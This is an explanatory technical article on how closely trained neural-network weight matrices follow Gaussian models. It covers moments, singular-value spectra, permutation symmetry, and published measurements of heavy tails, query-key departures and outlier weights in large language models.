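# Gaussian models of trained neural-network weight matrices: what the weights look like and where the models fail

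## Weight matrices and what a Gaussian model says about them

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights, which are arranged in rectangular tables called weight matrices. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them until the network does its task well. A Gaussian model of a weight matrix is a normal distribution (the bell curve, or its version in many dimensions) that describes the numbers in the table. Such a model is often exact before training, because the initial weights were drawn from a normal distribution. No Gaussian model is guaranteed to hold after training, but several come close, though they describe different properties of the matrix.

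### Layers, training and the random start

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and puts out another list,

$$y = \mathrm{act}(Wx + b),$$

in the notation of Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*. Here $W$ is the weight matrix, $b$ is a list of offsets called biases, and $\mathrm{act}$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The most common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. (Without some nonlinearity, two layers in a row would amount to one matrix multiplication.) Each number in the output belongs to one neuron, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ in the previous layer to neuron $i$ in this one. Neurons that belong neither to the input nor to the final output are hidden neurons.

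Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) trained a small image classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons each and ten outputs in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*. Each weight matrix between consecutive hidden layers has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a small batch of examples (32 images at a time in that classifier) the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

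$$W_{ij} \leftarrow W_{ij} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Popular variants such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, but a trained matrix is still its random start plus the sum of many small steps, and that sum contains whatever the network has learned.

The initial weights have to be random because two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights would always receive identical updates, and the network would in effect have one neuron fewer. Two initialisations are standard for a layer with $d$ inputs. The Gaussian one draws each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, and the uniform one draws each entry uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $+1/\sqrt{d}$. A uniform distribution on $\pm a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so the uniform initialisation has variance $1/(3d)$, a third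 of the Gaussian one. With ten inputs, the standard deviations are 0.316 for the Gaussian and 0.183 for the uniform. Both variances are proportional to $1/d$ so that the size of a neuron's sum over its $d$ inputs does not depend on $d$.

The uniform version is the default in the widely used library PyTorch, according to its *Source code for torch.nn.modules.linear*. Developers of large language models tend to prefer a normal distribution with a smaller spread. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on one such model, gives $\sqrt{2/(5d)}$ as the widely adopted standard deviation, where $d$ is now the width of the model. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives $0.5/\sqrt{d}$ and notes that this matches the 0.006 used for DeepSeek-V3, which has width 7,168. It also truncates the distribution at three standard deviations, so even weights initialized from a "Gaussian" may lack the far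 tails of a true Gaussian.

### One matrix, or a thousand of them

"The distribution of the weights" can mean the distribution of entries in a single trained matrix or the distribution of matrices across an ensemble. The matrix in the classifier above has 262,144 entries, enough for a very smooth histogram. An ensemble contains the matrices that the same layer ends up with over many training runs that differ only in the random seed. Hirst and Ramgoolam trained 1,000 copies of a network with 10 × 10 matrices in this way, and *Hyper-Representations* (2024) describes a similar collection with 1,000 seeds and one fixed set of training choices.

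A single matrix is enough to measure how many of its entries are large. Measuring whether the entries in positions (1,2) and (2,1) tend to rise and fall together requires an ensemble of matrices from repeated training runs, because each matrix contains only one value for each position. Training a frontier language model that many times is too expensive, so work on large models nearly always concerns the entries of single matrices, and work on correlations between particular entries concerns small networks.

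### Mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis

Four numbers summarise the shape of a histogram. The mean is the average. The variance is the average squared deviation from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Skewness is the average cubed deviation divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric histogram. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation divided by the squared variance.

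Take eight entries: −2, six zeros, and 2. The mean is 0. The variance is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. The cubes cancel, so the skewness is 0. The fourth powers add up to 32, so the kurtosis is 32/8 = 4. Now take four entries of −1 and four of +1. Mean, variance and skewness are the same as before, but the kurtosis is 1. (For a lopsided case, one entry of 2 and four of −0.5 again have mean 0 and variance 1, with a skewness of 1.5.)

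A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 whatever its mean and variance, so many authors subtract 3 and report the excess. The two sets of eight have excess kurtosis 1 and −2. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis* explains that −2 is the lowest possible value. A uniform distribution has excess kurtosis −1.2, and a normal distribution truncated at three standard deviations has about −0.17.

Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, it reflects rare large values much more than the general shape of the distribution. In a matrix of 10,000 otherwise Gaussian entries, a single entry at ten standard deviations raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 3.9, while the middle of the histogram looks the same. Some researchers therefore exclude extreme values. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, discards the smallest and largest tenth of the absolute values in each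 matrix before fitting a curve. A matrix can look Gaussian by that method and heavy-tailed by its kurtosis because the method ignores the largest values.

### Singular values

Unlike these four numbers, singular values depend on where the entries sit in the matrix. Multiplying by a matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves the length of (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

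Let $u$ and $v$ be vectors of length 1, meaning lists of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The matrix $\theta\,uv^{\mathsf T}$ has rank one, since its only nonzero singular value is $\theta$. Its output depends only on the input's component along $v$ and always lies along $u$. This is the simplest matrix that could count as a learned pattern, because it links one feature of the input to one feature of the output.

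The singular values of a large random matrix are very predictable. If a square $N \times N$ matrix has independent entries with mean 0 and variance $1/N$, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their exact density in the limit of large $N$.

### Four things "Gaussian" can mean

The weakest claim concerns the histogram. Plot the entries of one matrix, and a bell curve fits.

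A much stronger claim is that the entries are also independent draws from that same bell curve. This model, the simple Gaussian, has two parameters, a mean and a variance, and it describes a Gaussian initialisation exactly. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning built on the spectra of weight matrices, calls the absence of correlations the essential feature of Gaussian random matrices.

A Gaussian model can also drop the assumption that the entries are independent. The entries are then jointly Gaussian, which means that any weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Each entry has its own mean, and each pair has its own covariance (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together). This model describes an ensemble of matrices. Even for 10 × 10 matrices, it needs 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances, which are far too many to interpret and a lot to estimate from 1,000 runs.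 Hirst and Ramgoolam reduce the number of parameters to 13 by requiring that the distribution stay the same when the neurons change places.

Finally, the claim may be that the singular values (the spectrum) are distributed like those of a random matrix. This does not require the entries to have a bell-shaped distribution. Thamm and colleagues note that uniform and Gaussian initialization give the same distribution of singular values, so a matrix newly initialized with PyTorch's default has the spectrum of a random matrix even though the histogram of its entries is flat.

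The opposite failure, in which the histogram still looks Gaussian although the matrix contains a pattern, matters more in practice. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/1,000 has an entry standard deviation of 0.0316. Adding a rank-one pattern of strength $\theta = 3$, with every number in $u$ and $v$ equal to plus or minus $1/\sqrt{1000}$, moves each entry up or down by 0.003, a tenth of a standard deviation, and raises the variance of the entries by 0.9%. Their excess kurtosis goes from 0 to about −0.0002, but the chance error in measuring kurtosis from a million Gaussian entries is about 0.005, roughly thirty times larger than that change.

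The spectrum is another matter. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out what happens when one adds a fixed pattern to a large random matrix. For a square matrix with this variance, a pattern of strength $\theta$ greater than 1 produces a singular value at

$$\theta + \frac{1}{\theta},$$

which here is 3.33, well clear of the random values that stop at 2. The direction that goes with it is informative as well: by their formula, the squared cosine of the angle between it and the true $v$ is $1 - 1/\theta^2$, or 0.89. Someone who had no idea that there was a pattern could find it and read off most of it. Shuffle the million entries into random positions and the histogram stays exactly as it was, but the large singular value disappears.

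The pattern shifts the largest singular value only when $\theta$ is above a threshold. With $\theta = 0.9$ the largest singular value stays at 2 and the pattern is invisible in the positions of the singular values, so a matrix with a clean spectrum can still have a pattern. If every run in an ensemble had the same pattern in the same place, the entries would still be jointly Gaussian, with means of ±0.003 instead of 0. The same matrix can therefore be Gaussian by its histogram and as a member of its ensemble, but plainly not Gaussian by its spectrum.

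### Why the order of the neurons does not matter

Would different runs put a pattern in the same place? In general no, because hidden neurons have no natural order. Consider a network with one hidden layer, in which neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$. Leaving aside any offset at the end, its output is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{act}(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. In matrix terms, one swaps two rows of the incoming matrix (and the two biases), swaps the matching two columns of the outgoing matrix, and has a different set of weights that computes the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.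 It holds for any activation function, provided every neuron in the layer uses the same one. A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ orderings, a count that *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses to measure the redundancy in a network's weights. For ten neurons that is already 3,628,800.

The Gaussian weights at initialization have a larger symmetry than reordering the neurons. Rotating all the rows or all the columns of a simple Gaussian matrix by any angle does not change its distribution. Hirst and Ramgoolam explain that the trained network keeps only the reordering symmetry, because a rotation mixes the outputs of different neurons. This can turn a positive number into a negative one, and ReLU keeps positive numbers but sets negative ones to zero.

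Random initialization doesn't favour any ordering of the neurons, so neuron 3 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 3 in the next. The average of $W_{37}$ over a thousand runs is therefore an average over a thousand unrelated pairs of neurons. Sensible measurements on an ensemble don't depend on the ordering. Examples are the histogram of a matrix's entries and its singular values.

### What the models are for

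Gaussian models are most often used as null models, which describe what a matrix would look like if it held nothing learned. Thamm and colleagues call random matrix theory their "zero information hypothesis" and look for learned structure wherever a trained matrix departs from it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also uses kurtosis this way. It re-expresses a neuron's weights as scores over the words and word fragments that a language model can produce, and tracks the kurtosis of those scores in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 over four trillion tokens of training text. The excess kurtosis is near zero at initialisation, rises sharply early in training and then levels off. Although a departure from the null model is evidence of learning, a matrix that matches it may still have learned something. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a network that learns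 to copy another network whose weights are random. A perfect copy would hold a great deal of information, but its weights would look like pure noise.

Storage is a more practical reason to care about how weights are distributed. To save memory, engineers round each weight to one of a few levels (16 for four-bit weights), and the best levels depend on that distribution. Ding points out that the four-bit NormalFloat format is optimal if weights are normally distributed. The theory in *WaterSIC* (2026), a method for this kind of rounding, assumes that the rows of the matrix are independent Gaussian draws.

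Bayesian statisticians need a distribution for the weights, called the prior, before they see any data. They usually choose a simple Gaussian, largely because it is convenient. Ding cites measurements published in 2022 by Fortuin and colleagues, who found that the weights of fully connected networks were heavy-tailed after ordinary gradient training. If useful weights in such networks are heavy-tailed, a Gaussian prior gives too little probability to large weights.

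## How single weights are distributed, layer by layer

Ivan Bellido and Emile Fiesler asked whether trained networks have normally distributed weights in the title of a 1993 paper, which Ding cites as an early example. Small fully connected networks tend to end up with heavy-tailed entries. In large language models, most matrices stay close to a Gaussian apart from a few very large entries. The matrices that depart most from a Gaussian are usually the query and key matrices of the attention layers.

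### Small networks

Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, trained a deep belief network (an older design that learns the statistics of its inputs without labels) on 60,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Its three weight matrices, with about 1.6 million entries in total, started out Gaussian. Training skewed the first and third towards negative values. The middle matrix stayed nearly normal, with a mean close to zero, but developed long tails. Testolin and colleagues suspect that the very strong contrast of white digits on black caused the negative shift. When they trained a single-layer network on photographs of natural scenes, the shift disappeared, but the skew and the long tails remained.

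To find a better prior than the usual Gaussian, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) examined the weights that ordinary training produces in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They trained a fully connected network with 100 hidden neurons per layer on MNIST, without penalizing large weights, so that a penalty could not affect the distribution. The weights were clearly heavier-tailed than a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, exponential tails and kurtosis 6, fitted the tails reasonably well. The weights of a small convolutional network showed the same pattern.

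Next they fitted a Student-t distribution to each layer of ResNet20, a deeper image network. The Student-t is a bell-shaped family with one extra parameter, the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which sets how heavy the tails are. For $\nu > 4$ the excess kurtosis is $6/(\nu - 4)$, so $\nu = 10$ gives an excess of 1, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. The fitted $\nu$ was small in the layers near the input and much larger in the upper layers, where the weights were approximately Gaussian.

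The measurements were useful for choosing priors. In Bayesian versions of the fully connected network, heavy-tailed priors gave lower test error than Gaussian ones in nearly every setting, but their effect on the quality of uncertainty estimates was mixed.

In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) compared families of distributions on around 5,000 weight matrices from small fully connected networks. They divided the absolute value of each entry by the largest absolute value in the whole network, then fitted four families to each matrix: beta, truncated exponential, truncated normal and truncated Pareto (whose density falls as a power). The truncated normal had the highest likelihood for many of the first layers, mainly in networks trained on images of clothing or on a mix of letters and digits. The truncated Pareto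 had the highest likelihood for most of the later layers, and did better in deeper networks.

That looks like the reverse of the ResNet20 result, where the later layers were the Gaussian ones. The two results are hard to compare because the networks differ and because the best-fitting family here is only known to fit better than the other three. The truncated normal and the truncated Pareto also have only one parameter each, which has to account for both the size of a layer's weights (relative to the largest in the network) and the shape of their distribution. Girrbach and colleagues also found that the fitted curves were less skewed in later layers, which may simply mean that those layers have larger weights.

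### Nine large models, cut at three standard deviations

The weights of large models are usually described as Gaussian, often on weak evidence. *Spectra* (2024), a study of language models with 99 million to 3.9 billion parameters, bases this description on histograms with fitted bell curves. Such a fit mostly tests the centre of the distribution, because about 95% of Gaussian entries lie within two standard deviations of the mean. On an ordinary plot, heavy tails and Gaussian tails both look like a flat line just above the axis.

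Si, Jiang and Shen (2025), in *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, computed skewness and kurtosis for nine models that handle text, images or both. For each matrix they first discarded all entries more than three standard deviations from the mean, to limit the influence of outliers. Averaged over all layers of a model, the skewness was 0.00 for every model and the kurtosis ranged from 2.83 to 3.33. They considered this close enough to 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, to conclude that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution.

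But 3 is the kurtosis of a whole Gaussian, and they had removed the tails. Their paper does not give the value for a Gaussian cut at three standard deviations, but it takes only a few lines to work out. Let $\varphi$ be the standard normal density, cut it at $\pm c$, and let $p$ be the share of entries that survive. Integration by parts gives the second and fourth moments of what is left:

$$m_2 = 1 - \frac{2c\,\varphi(c)}{p}, \qquad m_4 = 3m_2 - \frac{2c^3\varphi(c)}{p}.$$

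For $c = 3$ we have $\varphi(3) = 0.00443$ and $p = 0.9973$, so $m_2 = 0.9733$ and $m_4 = 2.680$. The kurtosis is

$$\frac{m_4}{m_2^2} = \frac{2.680}{0.9733^2} = 2.83.$$

A Gaussian would therefore keep 99.73% of its entries and have a kurtosis of 2.83. (The same effect gives a truncated Gaussian initialisation its excess kurtosis of −0.17.) The cut changes heavy-tailed distributions far more. A Laplace distribution keeps 98.56% of its entries, and its kurtosis drops from 6 to 3.91. The Gaussian's 2.83 and the Laplace's 3.91 are the reference points for the measurements below, which come from Si and colleagues. The ± figures give the spread between matrices.

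| | Entries kept | Kurtosis after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| *Exact Gaussian* | 99.73% | 2.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 99.73% | 2.83 ± 0.00 |
| LLaMA-7B | 99.51% | 3.02 ± 0.24 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.49% | 3.06 ± 0.44 |
| Ovis1.6 | 99.40% | 3.10 ± 0.22 |
| SigLip | 99.39% | 3.12 ± 0.38 |
| Idefics3-8B | 99.39% | 3.12 ± 0.36 |
| SAM-h | 99.26% | 3.26 ± 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.36% | 3.27 ± 1.32 |
| ConvNeXt-xlarge | 99.18% | 3.33 ± 0.44 |
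| *Exact Laplace* | 98.56% | 3.91 |

Eight of the nine models are heavier-tailed than a Gaussian on both measures. LLaMA-7B lost 0.49% of its entries to the cut, where a Gaussian would lose 0.27%, even though its kurtosis of 3.02 looks almost identical to the Gaussian value of 3. ConvNeXt lost three times as many entries as a Gaussian would. The kurtosis values of the eight models lie between about a sixth and nearly half of the way from Gaussian to Laplace. These values are still fairly close to Gaussian, and the spreads are wide enough that many individual matrices could match a Gaussian while some could be far from it.

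LLaVA-NeXT's exact match with the Gaussian value is a little suspicious. Its spread of 0.00 means that practically every matrix had a value of 2.83, as freshly drawn Gaussian matrices would. But LLaVA-NeXT is a trained language model with image input added, and the other trained language models in the list vary a good deal from matrix to matrix. The software may have failed to load the trained weights, but this is only a guess.

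Other measurements also point to somewhat heavy tails. In *Learning from Students* (2024), Jordan Dotzel and colleagues fitted both a Gaussian and a Student-t to the weights of many networks (thirty, by Ding's count). Ding reads their results as correcting the Gaussian model towards heavier-tailed families. A Student-t approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ increases, so a better fit alone proves little. The strength of the evidence depends on how small the fitted $\nu$ is and how much better the Student-t fits.

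### A bell curve does not make the entries independent

Si and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that the entries are independent and identically distributed, like Gaussian noise. They take independence from earlier work, including that of Thamm and colleagues. They then argue that all entries must share one distribution, because the overall histogram is a single Gaussian and would not be if each independent entry had its own distribution.

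A Gaussian histogram does not show that a matrix's entries all have the same distribution. For example, suppose the entries of a large matrix are drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian, then all made positive in the top half and negative in the bottom half. The entries are still independent and their histogram is still a bell curve, but the entries in the top half have a different distribution from those in the bottom half.

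If every entry is Gaussian with mean zero but the standard deviations differ, the pooled histogram has heavier tails than a Gaussian. With half of the entries at standard deviation 1 and half at 2, the average variance is 2.5, the average fourth power is $3 \times (1 + 16)/2 = 25.5$, and the kurtosis is $25.5/2.5^2 = 4.08$, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Heavy tails in a pooled histogram can therefore come from mixing Gaussians of different widths, so one should look at matrices separately before calling a model heavy-tailed.

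A histogram cannot test the first assumption, that the weights are independent. Fortuin and colleagues found that this assumption fails in the convolutional layers of ResNet20, which apply small 3 × 3 filters to an image. Neighbouring weights in a filter tend to be positively correlated. These correlations are stronger in the later layers, which also have the most Gaussian histograms. For such networks, a correlated Gaussian prior classified images better than an independent one.

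Girrbach and colleagues tested for a different kind of dependence by shuffling the entries of trained matrices and checking whether this changed a statistic that depends mostly on the largest entry in each row and column. In most first layers the statistic changed significantly, because large weights were concentrated on certain input pixels. In later layers it did not change detectably, so the large weights there have no visible clustering in particular rows or columns, at least in these small networks. The statistic would not detect subtler patterns, such as a rank-one pattern spread evenly over the matrix.

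Si and colleagues tested an implication of their conclusion by filling a language model, DeBERTaV3-base, with Gaussian noise and training only the standard deviations. The model averaged 45.1 over eight language tasks, compared with 88.2 when all its weights were trained. They attribute the failure to the outliers that their cut had discarded, and revise their account of ideal weights to a truncated Gaussian plus a few outliers. Outliers may contribute, but a simpler explanation is that the noise has the right distribution of values without their learned arrangement, which adding large weights in random places would not restore.

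### Queries, keys and feed-forward layers

A language model has several kinds of weight matrix, and averaging over all of them hides the largest differences. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention part, where each token (a word or piece of a word) gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

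Write $x_i$ for the list of numbers that represents token $i$. The attention part multiplies it by three matrices to get a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$. The share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of a query. The block then adds up the values $v_j$ with these shares and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_o$. Thus $W_q$ and $W_k$ only determine how much each token takes from each other token, and they act inside an exponential. $W_v$ and $W_o$ carry the content. The feed-forward part of most recent models computes

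$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{act}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Its hidden neurons correspond to the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ and to the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$.

*WaterSIC* measures how closely Gaussian and Laplace distributions fit the weights in each layer of Llama-2-7B. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit. For the feed-forward, value and output matrices, the distance to the best Gaussian was under 1% in every layer, and the Gaussian fitted better than the Laplace in at least 30 of the 32 layers for each type. For the query and key matrices, the two fitted about equally well, with the Laplace fitting the key matrices better in roughly half of the layers. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern.

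A Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance under 1% is compatible with tails heavier than a Gaussian's. In LLaMA-7B, the older related model that Si and colleagues measured, the share of weights beyond three standard deviations exceeds the Gaussian share by only about 0.1 percentage points on each side, which would barely affect the distance.

Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, also found that the query, key, value and output entries of LLaMA 3.2-1B have visibly different distributions, while the three feed-forward types look much alike. They describe all seven types as normal, an assumption based on plots of 2,000 sampled entries. A Gaussian sample of that size has about five entries beyond three standard deviations, and a sample with LLaMA-7B's average tail would have about ten, so the plots could hardly show the difference. Their data do support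 a comparison of widths, in which the standard deviations of the seven matrix types form a profile that is similar within a model family and differs between families.

### The shape of the middle 80%

Ding's survey is the most systematic one of this kind. It covers twelve released models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and gives each matrix its own fit. The curve is a Weibull distribution for the magnitude of an entry,

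$$P(|W| > x) = e^{-(x/\lambda)^k},$$

in which $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line,

$$\ln\big(-\ln P(|W| > x)\big) = k\ln x - k\ln\lambda,$$

so one can plot the data in these coordinates and read off $k$ as the slope. A smaller $k$ means a more spread-out distribution, with more entries that are either very small or rather large. Ding fits the line to the middle 80% of magnitudes only.

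Gaussian magnitudes do not follow a Weibull distribution exactly, but over this range their line is nearly straight, with a slope of 1.2054. Ding checked this value on untrained versions of the Pythia models (whose developers published snapshots from throughout training) and got 1.205 ± 0.001. The value depends on the trimming, and without it the same procedure gives a Gaussian a slope of 1.151. Laplace magnitudes provide a second reference point. They follow an exponential distribution exactly, which is a Weibull distribution with $k = 1$.

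| Matrices | Models | Median $k$ in each model |
|---|---|---|
| *Gaussian reference* | | 1.205 |
| Feed-forward | all twelve | 1.186 to 1.204 |
| Query and key, keys shared between heads | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Qwen3-8B | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Query, key and value stored as one matrix | five Pythia models | 1.05 to 1.18 |
| *Laplace reference* | | 1 |
| Query and key, separate keys for each head | OLMo-1-7B, OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 to 0.99 |

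All twelve feed-forward medians fall just below the Gaussian reference, at most a tenth of the way to the Laplace reference, even though the typical size of the weights varies about tenfold between families. Training moves these matrices far from their starting values, so a lack of change during training does not explain their nearly Gaussian shape.

The query and key matrices are less Gaussian than the others in every model that stores them separately. In five of these seven models, they are between a fifth and half of the way from a Gaussian to a Laplace. In the two OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, they go past the Laplace. The departures in OLMo-1-7B are strongest from the middle of the network onwards, where even the output matrices drop to a $k$ of about 1.04. The most extreme matrix is the key matrix of block 2 in OLMo-2-7B, with $k = 0.25$. In a Weibull distribution with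 that shape, the 90th percentile of the magnitudes is about 120 times the median, against 2.4 times for a Gaussian. The fit is poor there, so this comparison is rough, but the matrix is clearly not Gaussian.

### Does the type of attention matter?

Attention runs in several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the query matrix. In standard multi-head attention, each head also has its own slice of the key matrix. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a key slice (four in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, seven in Qwen2.5-7B). The pattern in the table matches this distinction closely, and Ding suggests that a shared key slice may be less able to specialise.

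Ding presents this only as a correlation. The multi-head group contains just two models, both from the same developer, and they also differ from the others in training data, training recipe and internal scaling. The Llama measurements in *WaterSIC* are another reason for doubt. Llama-2-7B uses multi-head attention and Llama-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, yet both show the same mild departure, with query and key entries somewhere between Gaussian and Laplace. The methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something else about OLMo causes the very low values. Settling the question would require training two models that differ only in attention type.

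### Very large single weights

Trimming makes the shape estimate stable but ignores the tails. For a Gaussian, the middle 80% of magnitudes runs from 0.13 to 1.64 standard deviations. About three quarters of a Gaussian's fourth moment comes from entries above that range, so $k$ and kurtosis describe almost separate parts of the distribution.

The discarded part contains the least Gaussian entries. Ding could examine the tail block by block in eight of the twelve models, and all eight contained isolated weights far larger than the rest. The measure is the ratio of the largest magnitude in a block to the 99th percentile of magnitudes in that block, which would be around 2 for Gaussian blocks of these sizes. The median block had a ratio of 6.6 in the mildest model (Pythia-160m) and 27.7 in OLMo-1-7B, where the worst block reached 107. Excess kurtosis reached 446 in one OLMo-1-7B block and 257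 in one Pythia-410m block. These blocks pool several matrices of different widths, which adds to the kurtosis, but a twofold difference in width adds only one or two.

Ding traced how such weights arise in the smallest model, Pythia-70m. After the first training step, the largest entries were about as large as the fitted curve predicted. By step 5,000 of 143,000, one entry had grown to about 1.0, nearly ten times the 99th percentile. By the end of training it was 1.2, and the fitted curve gives an entry of that size a probability of around $10^{-45}$. Meanwhile, the middle of the distribution kept its shape.

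Very large weights can be disproportionately important. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Yu and colleagues that removing only a few weights from the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices of Llama-7B destroys its ability to generate text. A model of the weights that leaves out the extremes may therefore describe nearly every entry correctly but miss some of the most important ones.

However, kurtosis alone would mislead us about which matrices are unusual. Ding compared how well several statistics separate the multi-head query and key matrices from the feed-forward, value and output matrices. The two groups differ by 1.76 standard deviations in $k$ but by only 0.10 in excess kurtosis. A query matrix can be clearly non-Gaussian in the middle of its distribution without having unusual outliers.

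### A second population of small weights in Qwen

The one marked exception to the uniformity of feed-forward matrices is in the first few blocks of Alibaba's larger Qwen models, where many entries are about ten times smaller than the rest and the fitted $k$ falls as low as 0.34. Ding checked eleven Qwen models. All seven with 3 billion or more parameters had this second group of small weights, but the four with 1.5 billion did not, nor did any of the nine models from other families. The pattern does not show up in the model-wide medians because the deeper blocks are ordinary.

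Ding then examined the raw weights of Qwen2.5-7B to locate the small entries. In block 1, 5,031 of the 18,944 hidden neurons (27%) had at least 90% of their weights in the small population in all three matrices (gate, up and down), so both their incoming and outgoing weights were tiny. If small rows and columns had been placed independently in the three matrices, about 530 neurons would meet that condition. Splitting the histogram by neuron gives two separate humps, one near 0.001 for these neurons and one near 0.01 for the others. If the inputs are similar, a neuron whose weights are ten times smaller in all three matrices contributes roughly a thousandth as much to the output, so about a quarter of the neurons in this block may be nearly idle, though Ding did not measure their activity.

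This is a real counterexample to the argument from the histogram. The entries of one matrix do not share a distribution, and you can make a good guess at an entry's size if you know which neuron it belongs to.

Si and colleagues had noticed something similar in some of their histograms, which had sharp spikes at zero, mostly in early layers. One example they give is Qwen2.5-32B, which also has the largest spread of kurtosis in their table. The sharpest spikes were in the image network ConvNeXt. They list 36 of its matrices separately, and after the cut at three standard deviations the kurtosis ranges from 2.91 to 4.50, compared with 3.91 for a Laplace distribution cut the same way. When they also removed every entry smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, all 36 matrices had kurtosis between 2.85 and 3.20, which they took as confirmation that the remaining weights are Gaussian.

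Removing entries near zero lowers the kurtosis of any distribution. These entries add almost nothing to the sums of squares and fourth powers, but they count in the averages, so if they make up a tenth of a matrix, deleting them cuts its kurtosis by about a tenth. In the most extreme matrix, removing entries smaller than 0.001 in magnitude lowered the kurtosis from 4.50 to 2.97, so at least a third of the entries must have been that small. The rest may well be close to Gaussian, but a description of that matrix also has to include the entries that were removed.

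## Why training keeps some weights Gaussian and not others

A training step multiplies a weight by some factor and adds something to it:

$$w' = a\,w + b.$$

If $a$ is a constant slightly below 1 and the successive $b$'s are small and nearly independent, the weight ends up Gaussian. If $a$ is itself random, the weight can end up with a power-law tail. Several explanations of trained weights differ mainly in what they assume about $a$ and $b$. The simplest explanation, that the weights have hardly moved during training, requires no assumptions about either.

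### Weights that hardly move

In a very wide network, each output adds up contributions from so many weights that a tiny change in each is enough to fit the training data. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights $w_0$:

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the opposite case, the rich or feature-learning regime, training changes what the hidden neurons respond to.

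Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, give a condition for laziness. Take a linear model with $D$ weights and $N$ training examples, where the inputs have typical size 1 and the initial weights have typical size $1/\sqrt{D}$. Of all the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent finds the one closest to the start. Correcting one example changes each weight by about $1/D$, and $N$ such changes add up like random steps to about $\sqrt{N}/D$. Relative to the initial weight, that is

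$$\frac{\sqrt{N}/D}{1/\sqrt{D}} = \sqrt{N/D}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a million weights, each weight moves by about 3% of its initial size. If the changes are unrelated to the initial values, they raise the variance by only 0.1%, and the histogram keeps its shape. The same would be true of any other initial shape, including the uniform distribution PyTorch uses by default.

Language models are far from meeting this condition. Pythia-6.9B, for example, has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Tokens aren't independent examples, but the gap is very large.

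### Far from the start and still Gaussian

Ding compared the first and last snapshots of 360 matrices from the five Pythia models. In 347 of them, the total change had a larger norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) than the initial matrix. The median cosine between a matrix's initial and final entries ranged from 0.03 to 0.47 across the models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the feed-forward and attention-output matrices kept nearly the same shape parameter $k$ throughout training, for reasons Ding leaves unresolved.

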